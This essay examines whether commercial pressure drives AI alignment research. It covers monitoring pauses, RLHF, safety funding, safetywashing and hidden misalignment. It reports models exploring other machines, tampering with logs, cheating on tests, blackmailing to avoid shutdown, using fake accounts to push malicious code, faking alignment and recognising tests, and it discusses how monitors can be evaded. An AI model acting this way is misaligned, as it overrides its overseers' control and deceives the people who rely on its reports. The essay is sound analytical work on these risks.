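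A company can also benefit a lot from a model it doesn't sell. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for more than 150 years. A withheld model can write code and plan experiments for its successor. Because the company gives up sales but keeps much of the benefit to its research, a refusal to allow public release would put less pressure on it than Aschenbrenner assumed.

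Withholding a model doesn't protect outsiders from it either. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible for the breach was an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

An earlier case suggests how a company decides that internal use is safe enough. In July OpenAI described how it had resumed using an unreleased model internally after the model had taken misaligned actions. Researchers first replayed some of the situations in which it had misbehaved, this time with a new monitoring system. The model still misbehaved, but the system caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be minor. In one of these, the model explored other live machines without a good reason and tried to get into some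 that belonged to other employees.

### How much time the companies lost

| What the company held back | Stage | Main fault | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased OpenAI model | Staff use | Misalignment | Until OpenAI had better monitoring |
| OpenAI's runs with code or internet tools, after the breach | Training and testing | Containment and misalignment | Varied by task |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning, summer | Training | Containment and misalignment | Two weeks |
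| OpenAI's largest planned run | Training | Too little evidence of alignment and of working safeguards | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Astra | Public release | Dangerous skill | Probably under four weeks |
| OpenAI's most capable models, September | Training, testing and use with tools | Containment and misalignment | Up to 11 days |
| Pre-training of an Anthropic model | Training | Security | Unknown |
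| The strongest models at both companies | Public release | Misalignment and dangerous skill, according to staff | Unknown |

OpenAI's two dated pauses add up to 25 days at most. Monitoring also slows research if the company has a fixed amount of computing and has to take the monitors' share from other work. OpenAI had about 14 weeks of research under the new system from mid-August to early December, excluding the September pause. Over those weeks, it would have lost the equivalent of 9 days if half of its computing went to monitored models, or 16 days if all of it did. Together, the pauses and monitoring add up to five to six weeks.

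The true figure could easily be higher, because this estimate leaves out the engineers' time, the largest run and the run that OpenAI abandoned in September. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* notes that a significant number of other tasks also stayed paused until OpenAI moved them to safer environments. But the figure could also be lower, since researchers presumably did other useful work during the pauses.

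If time horizons double every 129 days, as METR estimates, a six-week delay leaves a developer with a model whose horizon is about 20% shorter than it would have been. A year of growth at the same rate makes the horizon seven times as long. The loss matters to a company trying to stay ahead of a rival, but it is small next to the year's progress. Anthropic did not announce a comparable halt, so the field as a whole probably lost less than OpenAI did.

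Customers waited even less. In *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab*, the journalist Casey Newton (2026) lists a post about GPT-6 Astra dated 3 September, 27 days after OpenAI first flagged the model, so the release apparently slipped by less than four weeks. OpenAI also stopped some work in July, which may have delayed the release a little more. It soon released more models. Its *Safety* newsroom lists updates to GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 7 October, six days after the second pause ended, then GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the models that Hong tried on Epoch AI's own tasks, came out later that autumn.

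### What the forecast got right and wrong

Aschenbrenner was right that frightening incidents would arrive before a solution did, and that companies trying to win would slow down anyway. He was also right that doubt could cause a delay. OpenAI slowed Astra's release because it could not rule out a Critical level of skill, though it had not confirmed one. Employees had some influence too. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. Alignment has also become a condition for going ahead, at least on paper. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run.

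But these delays were the companies' own decisions rather than a refusal by society, and the companies also decided when to end them. The American government's review of new models was voluntary. In Britain, the government's AI Security Institute warned in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that AI progress had outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, but said it was not seeking to impose requirements. There were lawsuits and joint statements about slowing down, but in August Axios wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping".

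Aschenbrenner also imagined a finished system that still needed permission for its release. In 2026 the problems arose earlier, while OpenAI was still training and testing its models. At that stage the public had nothing to refuse and mostly didn't know the models existed.

His biggest mistake so far was to think a developer would need a convincing solution to alignment before it could continue. OpenAI continued after closing some network routes, adding monitors and restricting what its models could reach. These measures are workarounds, because they let the company keep building stronger models that it still can't trust. They took weeks and a lot of computing, which gives OpenAI some reason to want better-aligned models, but so far it has been able to spare the time and computing.

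The forecast was about systems smarter than people, and according to Mills the internal models had not yet reached that level. The workarounds could fail before the models reach it. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning is of little use if the model hides that reasoning, and offline training protects outsiders only as long as engineers find the gaps before the models do. If the workarounds failed, a developer would have to solve alignment or stop, as Aschenbrenner expected. It would also have a model too dangerous to sell but extremely useful in its own laboratory, and under the arrangements of late 2026 the developer itself would decide whether to keep using it.

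## Which alignment problems attract researchers and money

OpenAI built new barriers and monitors within weeks of the Hugging Face breach, because it would not resume much of its most advanced work without them. Ethan Mollick had described this kind of reaction in December 2025, in the One Useful Thing essay that applied Hughes's term to AI. He argued that AI companies concentrate their work on the bottlenecks in their systems, and that fixing one can suddenly make many new uses possible.

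Mollick's examples include mathematics, which models improved at quickly once it had become an obvious barrier, and image generation. Companies that wanted AI to make slide presentations at first had their models write code to assemble each slide, with rather dull results. In late 2025 Google released Nano Banana Pro, which could draw pictures containing legible text, and Google's NotebookLM began producing each slide as a single image. Models had been able to plan a presentation for over a year, so better pictures were the main thing missing.

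Both examples have other explanations, so a quick solution doesn't prove that the problem was holding developers back. Few customers were waiting for a model that could solve olympiad problems, but software can check mathematical answers, which makes it unusually easy to train models in mathematics. Google had reason to improve the pictures its models make whether or not anyone wanted slides. Mollick's essay also contains a counterexample, in which attention from developers didn't produce a solution. Models don't permanently learn from the tasks they do, and memory had hardly improved even though many companies were working on this.

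Some of the weaknesses Mollick lists are mild alignment problems. For example, chatbots agree with people when they should push back, which makes them poor therapists. A company has a reason to fix this if its users notice and complain, but it may have less reason to fix a fault that users enjoy or never see.

### Human feedback

Alignment research has removed a commercial obstacle at least once, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Paul Christiano worked on it at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and explained his reasons in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023).

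Christiano thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was to have people evaluate a model's actions and train it to do what they rated highly. He expected simple versions to have problems, because people can't always tell whether an action is good. But he thought researchers would learn more by building the method and studying its failures than by arguing about them. Most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered human evaluations too expensive to be practical.

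OpenAI's alignment team then applied the method to GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
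2. Contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model to predict the rankings, using about 33,000 prompts.
3. The researchers trained GPT-3 to produce answers that the second model scored highly, using about 31,000 prompts.

People preferred answers from the resulting model, InstructGPT, over GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons when both models had 175 billion parameters. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which was about 135 times as large. On tasks that required using only the information provided, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, estimated that RLHF accounted for only 5% to 20% of the tuned model's total cost.

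It is less clear how much of this commercial value came from RLHF itself. Christiano wrote that RLHF mattered little to companies' profits because imitating good examples worked nearly as well. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, a critic replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had done as much for AI as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano answered that it mattered much more that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to talk directly with users and made it much easier to try, and that most people hadn't noticed how far models had improved since GPT-3.

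The InstructGPT study has some evidence on this, because it included a model trained only on the first step, imitation. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to that model 73% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. That gap seems larger than "nearly as well" suggests, although contractors' preferences may not predict what customers would buy.

GPT-3 came out in 2020 and ChatGPT in November 2022. According to the critic, no other company focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system by then, apart from Anthropic, which many of the same people had joined. Christiano thinks others would have done so eventually. But the companies with the most to gain were slow to recognise the lag. People worried about alignment started the research, and it then spread through the industry because it was commercially valuable.

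### Models that cheat on tests

Early in 2025, programmers complained that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made their tests pass without solving the problem. *Reward Hacking in Claude Code RL Training* gives the simplest example, in which the model writes a program that just prints the answers the tests expect and fails on any other input. Researchers call this reward hacking because training rewards the model for passing tests, however it passes them.

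Taking shortcuts on tasks wastes customers' time and is easy to demonstrate, so Anthropic had good reason to work on it. In May 2025, three months after releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, which it said were 65% less likely than the older model to take shortcuts on tasks that particularly invite them. If the older model took shortcuts on 40 of 100 such tasks, the new ones would do so on 14.

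But the problem came back on harder tasks. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reports that METR found the later Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of one set of programming tasks. In June 2026 Cursor, which sells a coding tool, had another model audit 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on a standard coding test. In 63% of the successful runs, Opus 4.8 had found a known solution rather than working one out.

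A model that looks up an answer may have been able to solve the problem on its own. In one of Cursor's comparisons, Opus 4.8 passed 91% of the tests under the usual conditions and 82% under stricter ones. So the cheating raised its score by about nine points, much less than the 63% figure might suggest.

The rates can't show a steady trend because each comes from different tasks. Cursor found more cheating in newer models, except OpenAI's. Rogero cites two other studies. One found more cheating in more capable models, except Anthropic's, and the other found less.

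Developers have tried several ways to stop models from cheating. The easiest is to tell the model not to, but this did little in a 2025 METR test. The model cheated 80% of the time with the original instructions, 80% with "please do not cheat" added, and 95% when told to use only methods the designer probably intended. Making the tests harder to exploit works better, although agents look for other routes. When the team behind the Chinese model Qwen blocked some commands that reached the code-sharing site GitHub, its agents tried different commands.

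Anthropic has also tried telling a model during training that cheating is allowed. If the model then cheats, it isn't learning to break instructions, and developers can see which tests need repair. The method reduces some of the harm, but it has known gaps, and nobody fully understands why it works.

Customers will keep complaining, because the cheating also affects ordinary work. The research organisation Transluce searched real coding sessions for cases where agents exaggerated their success or weakened the checks on their work. According to Rogero, nearly 2% of the sessions contained a severe case. At that rate, a programmer who runs ten sessions a day would see about one a week.

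Developers have weaker reasons to stop their models from cheating on public benchmarks, because cheating makes the models look better. Cursor's model, Composer 2.5, had the largest gap between usual and strict scores on one benchmark. Cursor was honest in saying that it didn't consider the higher score reliable, but keeping quiet would have made its model look better.

### How much effort goes to safety

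At ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, the share of accepted papers about safety rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026. A language model classified the papers by title and abstract. The count includes alignment, interpretability and protection against misuse, but not fairness or ordinary accuracy. It also excludes reports, preprints and companies' unpublished research.

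A broader definition gives a larger share. In *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moore and colleagues looked at 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities. They classified 1,178 of them, about 12%, as work on safety and reliability.

The field has far fewer people than one might guess from the number of papers. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety. His estimate includes staff at the leading developers but leaves out people who spend part of their time on safety, such as an engineer who stops a coding model from cheating on tests while working to improve it.

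| Measure | Safety | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Conference papers, 2026, before NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 accepted papers |
| Papers from selected companies and universities, 2020 to March 2025 | 1,178 | 9,439 papers on generative AI |
| Annual grants from one of the largest philanthropic funders | Very roughly $180 million | About $190 billion of venture capital for AI in 2025 |
| OpenAI's monitoring, August 2026 | About 20% extra computing | The computing that runs the monitored models |

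The philanthropic figure is about a thousandth of the venture capital figure. Neither includes what large companies spend from their own revenue, on data centres or on safety. A rough estimate that circulates in the field puts spending on capabilities at 250 times spending on safety, but the ratio depends heavily on what counts as safety. If OpenAI's monitors count, the company spends about 20 cents on safety for every dollar it spends running the monitored models.

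The computing a company uses for alignment is more informative than the computing it promises. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing it had secured so far to a new team, Superalignment, which would work out how to control AI much smarter than people. The team broke up the following year, and people familiar with it told *Fortune* that it never received that much. Its research concerned future systems, and OpenAI could keep training and selling models without it. In 2026 OpenAI gave a comparable proportion of computing to monitors because it had decided not to run its strongest models without them.

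Governments and investors also pay for some work. The British government's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme that seeks mathematical proof that an AI system stays below a stated level of risk. Companies have few commercial reasons to fund that work in the near term. Investors have preferred products that businesses can install now. In 2025 the network company F5 agreed to buy CalypsoAI, which protects AI applications from attack, for $180 million, about as much as one of the largest safety funders gives in a year. But investors sometimes pay for research that is further from the market. Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting how models work, raised $50 million the same year.

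### What the companies publish

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts by topic the 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024. The table compares these with the 2,328 safety papers from the three conferences since 2019, although the categories match only roughly.

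| Area | Company papers | Conference papers |
|---|---|---|
| Training with human feedback, and better ways to supervise | 31 (39%) | 621 (27%) |
| Interpretability, or explaining a model's inner workings | 19 (24%) | 657 (28%) |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 (13%) | 584 (25%) |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or behaviour | 9 (11%) | 55 (2%) |
| Safety by design | 2 (3%) | 27 (1%) |
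| Deliberately misaligned models built for study | 1 (1%) | 5 (0.2%) |
| Risks from AI systems interacting | 0 | 45 (2%) |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | 9 (0.4%) |

Delaney and colleagues considered three incentives for a company to work on each research area: its reputation, regulation, and whether the research makes its products more useful. Companies have all three incentives to work on human feedback, because it makes a chatbot more helpful, less likely to insult people and less likely to produce something illegal. Robustness lets companies sell AI for riskier jobs, such as driving or surgery.

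They expected companies to have little reason to take up three of the neglected areas:

- **Deliberately misaligned models.** Researchers build these to study deception and similar behaviour safely. The work can alarm the public, give regulators evidence for new rules, and make it easier for a court to find that a company knew about a danger.
- **Interacting systems.** If AI systems from several companies cause harm together, it may be unclear whom to blame, so no single company has much reason to prevent it.
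- **Safety by design.** This means replacing today's methods with ones whose safety is easier to prove. It would take years, and the first such systems would probably be less capable.

Commercial incentives alone don't explain interpretability research very well. It benefits products indirectly, yet it ranked second among the company papers. Delaney and colleagues suggest this may reflect the history and values of Anthropic, which produced most of the papers. Anthropic researchers also pioneered the study of deliberately misaligned models, apparently against the company's commercial interest.

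The count is noisy because it includes only published papers, usually assigns them by their first author's employer, and puts each in a single category. In a comment on *IAPS* (Stein-Perlman, 2024), a forum post about the study, Arthur Conmy said the data missed about half of Google DeepMind's work on one kind of interpretability in that period. If so, interpretability's true share was higher, which makes the commercial explanation even weaker.

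Delaney and colleagues expected companies to do more work on control once outsiders had shown it was promising. The monitors and barriers of 2026 are examples of control, but models breaking out of tests seem to have persuaded OpenAI more than any paper did. Many of these measures would also hardly appear in a count of papers, because a company can install a monitor without publishing anything.

### Windfalls, taxes and relabelled progress

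People who study these incentives distinguish alignment windfalls from alignment taxes. Both are investments that a company expects will help align very powerful AI. A windfall also improves the company's finances over the next 3 to 12 months, while a tax worsens them. RLHF was a windfall. Training a model not to seek money or influence would probably be a tax, because an agent that pursues its goals less forcefully may earn its owner less.

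Ouyang and colleagues used "alignment tax" more narrowly, to mean the abilities a model loses in alignment training. InstructGPT initially did worse than GPT-3 on some tests of reading and translation. Mixing in more of the original training removed most of the loss, and people liked the answers no less, so research can reduce the alignment tax.

A safety measure that acts as a tax in some circumstances can save money in others. Suppose monitoring adds $20 million to the cost of a training run, and stopping the run costs $5 million a day. The monitoring is a tax if the run would have continued safely without it, but it saves the company money if it prevents a pause of more than four days. A company's incentive to pay for monitoring therefore depends partly on what happens after an accident, including whether anyone makes the company stop.

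Windfalls are harder to identify than this suggests, because improvements in capability can look like improvements in safety. To measure how closely the two go together, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score based on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They then calculated how well the models' ranking by this score matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe.

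| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising what is morally relevant | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 79% |
| Calibration error | Knowing how likely an answer is to be right | 20% |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get around safeguards | −31% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's opinion | −67% |
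| Biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −88% |

Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly tracked capability. A company could improve its score on those by training a bigger model and then advertise the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They think it can happen without bad intentions, for instance when researchers describe ordinary work as safety research because that is what a funder wants. Any count of safety papers may therefore include some capability research.

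The correlations don't prove that capability causes the safety scores. Companies that can afford the largest models may also do the most safety training, and all the models date from 2024 or earlier. A benchmark can measure something important even if capable models do well on it. But if larger models will know more about ethics anyway, researchers who want to make a difference should probably work on other problems, such as sycophancy, which got worse as models improved.

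Sycophancy also shows why complaints are an unreliable guide. Some users dislike a chatbot that agrees with everything they say, but others prefer it, and the people who rate answers for RLHF may reward agreement too. A company that follows its users' preferences could make the problem worse while its satisfaction scores rise.

### Cost, danger or conviction

Commercial cost largely explains which alignment problems get the most money. Developers have put a lot of work into getting models to follow instructions, reducing test-cheating and monitoring agents, all of which affect whether they can sell or train a model. Theories of directed technical change would predict roughly this pattern, since solving these problems is profitable for the developer.

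RLHF, interpretability and the study of deliberately misaligned models all owed a great deal to people who were worried about future AI and worked on these problems before there was much money in them. Philanthropy supported some of them. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the conference papers, twelve times as many as the next philanthropic funder. In 2019 dedicated safety organisations or funders had a part in five of the nine safety papers. By 2026 their share had fallen to 150 of the 954 that could be checked, because researchers elsewhere had taken up the subject.

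The share of safety papers rose fastest after ChatGPT appeared, from 1.5% in 2023 to 4.2% in 2024. ChatGPT made AI more profitable, but it also made AI more frightening and easier to study, so commercial interest may not be what drew those researchers in.

Expected danger seems to have less influence than cost or conviction on which problems researchers work on. Only 34 of the 2,328 conference papers were mainly about scheming and deception, and 14 were about control or deliberately misaligned models. Work on these subjects often appears in reports and preprints instead, so the real imbalance is smaller than these counts suggest. Researchers also disagree about which dangers are greatest, and may reasonably choose a less serious problem that they know how to study. Even so, it is unlikely that the most dangerous problems are so often the ones whose solutions also improve a product.

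A danger attracts money faster once it has harmed a developer. The dangers of interacting AI systems may now test this. In 2024, Delaney and colleagues thought companies might neglect these dangers because nobody would know whom to blame. But the 1,200 agents that shared a message board in July 2026 all belonged to OpenAI, which had to halt some of its own training afterwards. If such harm motivates developers, their work on how agents behave together should now grow quickly, at least for agents owned by the same company.

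## Whether fixing visible failures also fixes hidden ones

Hidden misalignment doesn't lose a developer customers or stop its training runs, at least until something goes wrong, so companies have little commercial reason to work on it directly. That would matter much less if fixing visible failures also fixed hidden ones.

### The argument from the market

Haydn Belfield expressed the hopeful view in the title of a March 2023 Vox article, *If your AI model is going to sell, it has to be safe*. A month earlier, Microsoft's Bing chatbot had insulted and threatened users, which embarrassed the company and gave it an obvious reason to make the next version behave better.

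A broader version of the argument is that AI companies face the same pressures as other companies. They lose customers to competitors if they ignore what those customers want, and the law limits what they can sell. Customers and regulators would therefore shape the values of AI systems more than developers' own opinions do. But this assumes that developers can give a model the values that customers and regulators want, and whether they can is the technical problem of alignment.

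The physicist Anthony Aguirre told Canadian parliamentarians, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that lack of trust is the main barrier to wider use of AI in the economy. If that is right, a developer with a trustworthy system would win customers, but Aguirre wanted companies to make their systems trustworthy by building and testing tools for single purposes, such as keeping a calendar.

In 2025 some people went further and argued that alignment was happening by default. Models learn from human writing what people consider good, and a modest amount of training seems to bring this out. Developers had trained each generation harder than the last, yet the models mostly got better at doing what developers intended, and their written reasoning was usually honest. The argument became harder to defend in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked another company and tried to tamper with logs. Still,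 anyone who read their messages could see that the agents were misaligned.

### What customers can check

Critics reply that the market rewards systems that appear to do what customers want, and a misaligned system can appear to do so too. Suppose a historian asks a chatbot for quotations from a scanned document that the chatbot can't read. The historian will be disappointed if the chatbot admits this, but will think it has done the job if it invents quotations in the right style. If the historian checks one quotation in 20, 95% of the invented ones will go undetected.

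The company hears only about the other 5%. It could reduce these complaints by training the model to admit what it can't read, but making the model's made-up text more convincing would reduce them too. Training that rewards satisfied users can produce the second result, even though no engineer would choose it.

Critics of Belfield's argument expect companies to prevent another visible failure like Bing's, but they doubt that commercial pressure will produce much research on deception, because users don't complain about deception they don't notice. They have similar doubts about Aschenbrenner's forecast, which relied more on public refusal than on sales, because the public can't refuse a danger it doesn't know about.

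Both sides expect companies to try hard to make models do what customers ask. They disagree about whether a model that behaves well where customers can check will also behave well where they can't.

### Why the failures so far may be the easy ones

In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger accepted much of the optimists' evidence. Hubinger considered most current language models pretty well aligned and expected developers to succeed if they only had to train away faults they could detect, a task about as hard as inventing the steam engine. But Hubinger thought the real problem might be closer in difficulty to the Apollo programme.

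Researchers could correct the faults found so far because they could read what a model had done, judge it and retrain the model. The misaligned models wrote their plans in their reasoning, hid them badly and treated made-up test scenarios as real. Researchers will lose the ability to correct faults this way if models do work too complicated for people to judge, or get better at hiding their aims. Hubinger already saw signs that models were getting better at recognizing tests.

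The danger that worried Hubinger most comes from training models on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business. In early 2024 Hubinger gave it a 20% to 25% chance of being catastrophic. The reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Customers would pay a lot for an AI that can run a company, so developers have good reason to train one.
2. This training rewards gaining money and influence, and it favours models that pursue lasting goals of their own.
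3. A model with such goals has a reason to act aligned during training, because training might otherwise change the goals.
4. Once it acts aligned, it earns full reward, so training has nothing left to correct.

If this is right, customers' demand would help create the hidden fault, and nobody would have a reason to look for it because customers would be satisfied. The second step is the most doubtful, because developers had done little of this training when Hubinger wrote. AI agents can now finish much longer tasks, but a week of programming is still quite different from a year of running a business.

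Hubinger has revised other estimates in the argument as new evidence came in. In 2024, Hubinger put the chance of catastrophe from pre-training alone at 5% to 10%, then cut it to between 1% and 5% after much larger models turned out not to develop harmful aims that way.

### Training on the test

Anthropic has tested whether a fix for one failure carries over to others. In fictional scenarios, its Claude 4 models sometimes did serious harm to reach a goal or avoid being shut down. In one, a model working as an email agent learns that an engineer is about to decommission it and finds evidence that the engineer is having an affair. Some models threatened to reveal the affair.

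In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 in different ways and measured how often they misbehaved in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. The model's pre-training ended before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so the pre-training data could not have included it.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour on the test |
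|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in cases like the test | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar cases, with ethical reasoning in the answers | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of these cases | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advising people on their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The researchers' first method was the obvious one of training the model on about 10,000 examples in which it did the right thing in situations very like those in the test. The model still misbehaved on 15% of the test. Training on examples in which the model explained its ethical reasons worked much better.

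In the advice examples, the person has the dilemma and the model only discusses it. These examples are much less like the test, but they worked as well with 1/28 as much text. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Claude rewrote each one to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, and without this step the model misbehaved 19% of the time.

The last two rows look equally good on the test, but a broader automated audit of many other kinds of misbehaviour showed a difference. The model trained on advice did best overall in the audit, while training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour there. Anthropic had used such cases to train Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model it sold. That model hardly ever blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the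 newer methods.

Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training on the test risky, because it makes the test less able to detect misalignment while leaving most of the misalignment in place. For example, if a model would misbehave in 100 kinds of situation and the test covers three of them, training on those three brings the measured rate of misbehavior to zero but leaves the other 97, and the developer no longer has a warning that the model is misaligned.

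They trace the original failure to Claude 4's training in avoiding harm, which consisted almost entirely of conversations. When the model worked as an agent, it seems to have fallen back on how AIs behave in stories. It misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. In a related experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Fixes that addressed this cause also worked in other kinds of cases, which rehearsing the right answer to one kind of case did not achieve.

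This is partly good news for people who rely on the market, because the fix that carried over also needed the least text. But Anthropic could tell that it carried over only because it audited behaviour that customers had mostly not seen. A company that checked only the failure people had complained about would have had no reason to prefer that fix, except perhaps its lower cost.

The experiments used small and mid-sized models that were no longer the newest. Kutasov and colleagues also don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when its training rewards cheating. They acknowledge that their audits can't rule out situations in which Claude would choose to do something catastrophic, since even a broad audit contains only the situations that a person or program included.

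### Other evidence on what carries over

Training a model against a measured failure can also improve its behavior on tests that weren't used to develop the fix. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten failures that already had public benchmarks, including deception and sycophancy. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method and trained a model for about half an hour on one chip. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. These results are for the best methods, so a typical fix may not generalize as well.

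A visible failure can also cause a hidden one. Hubinger notes that models that learn to cheat in training can become misaligned in other ways, including by pretending to be aligned. Telling a model that cheating is allowed, as Anthropic tried with its coding models, seems to make this less likely. So a company that deals with cheating because programmers complain may prevent some hidden misalignment too. This is probably the strongest argument for relying on commercial pressure.

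But the same alignment training can leave models with different values, depending on what they read beforehand. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed this by having models read different documents about how the models were meant to behave before the usual alignment training. So a developer who sees a model behave well in the cases it trained on doesn't know what the model learned from them.

New failures also turned up after Anthropic had largely dealt with blackmail. Its researchers explored a wide range of simulated workplaces and found agents altering records, hiding a change to a program, and mislabelling a transcript.

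*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) gave a less hopeful assessment in December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*. Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic studies the inner workings of models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgment rather than a measurement, but Lindsey works for the company that published the most encouraging experiments and has probably seen many that it didn't publish.

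Fixing a visible failure therefore seems to fix hidden ones sometimes, mostly when the fix addresses a cause they share. Developers can't yet count on this, and they may not be able to tell when it has happened.

### Whether anyone would notice

During a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Better training might have improved them, or they might have recognised that they were being tested. Either would produce good behaviour in the test, but only better training would make the models safer outside it.

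The same difficulty affects the benchmarks that companies publish. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. When a model scores well on an alignment benchmark, outsiders can hardly tell whether its training made it safer or taught it to game the benchmark.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) tries to assess hidden misalignment directly. Anthropic claims that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that it doesn't know about and that affects their behaviour generally. It gives four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to go wrong, the training its models received, and tests of those models.

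The combined strength of the four arguments depends on whether they can fail for the same reason. Suppose someone starts with a 20% chance of hidden misalignment and each argument halves the odds. Together they reduce the chance to about 1.5%. But two of the arguments, experience with earlier models and tests of current ones, assume that hidden misalignment would show up. If a misaligned model could pass unnoticed, those two arguments no longer lower the odds, and the chance is about 6%.

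Anthropic lists this among the report's limitations because its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. For misalignment that appears only in particular situations, Anthropic claims only that the expected harm is low. According to the commentary in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

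In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic, as a best guess, that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

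The review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto it but made no redactions. METR thought the risk was low mainly because the model had limited ability. This gives little comfort about the future, since developers are working to make models more capable, and METR's reason would no longer apply if a more capable model had the same hidden faults.

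People may also become less able to see what models are doing. A model is monitorable to the extent that people can tell from its actions, outputs and other evidence whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. AISI has tracked monitorability in its tests of new models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they expected.

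A developer could then record fewer incidents while missing more. Suppose a model misbehaves 1,000 times a month and monitors catch 90% of the cases, so they record 900 and miss 100. The next model misbehaves half as often, but monitors catch only 45% of the cases, so they record 225 and miss 275. Recorded incidents have fallen by three-quarters, which would look like progress, but undetected ones have nearly tripled.

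### A lag that nobody can measure

Finding north without a magnetic needle was a well-defined critical problem because a navigator could check a new compass against the stars. There is no comparable test for whether a model behaves well even where nobody can check. A team that looks for hidden misalignment for a year and finds none may have solved the problem, looked in the wrong places, or studied a model that was aligned all along. Its manager will find it easier to fund a team that cut a known failure from 22% to 1%.

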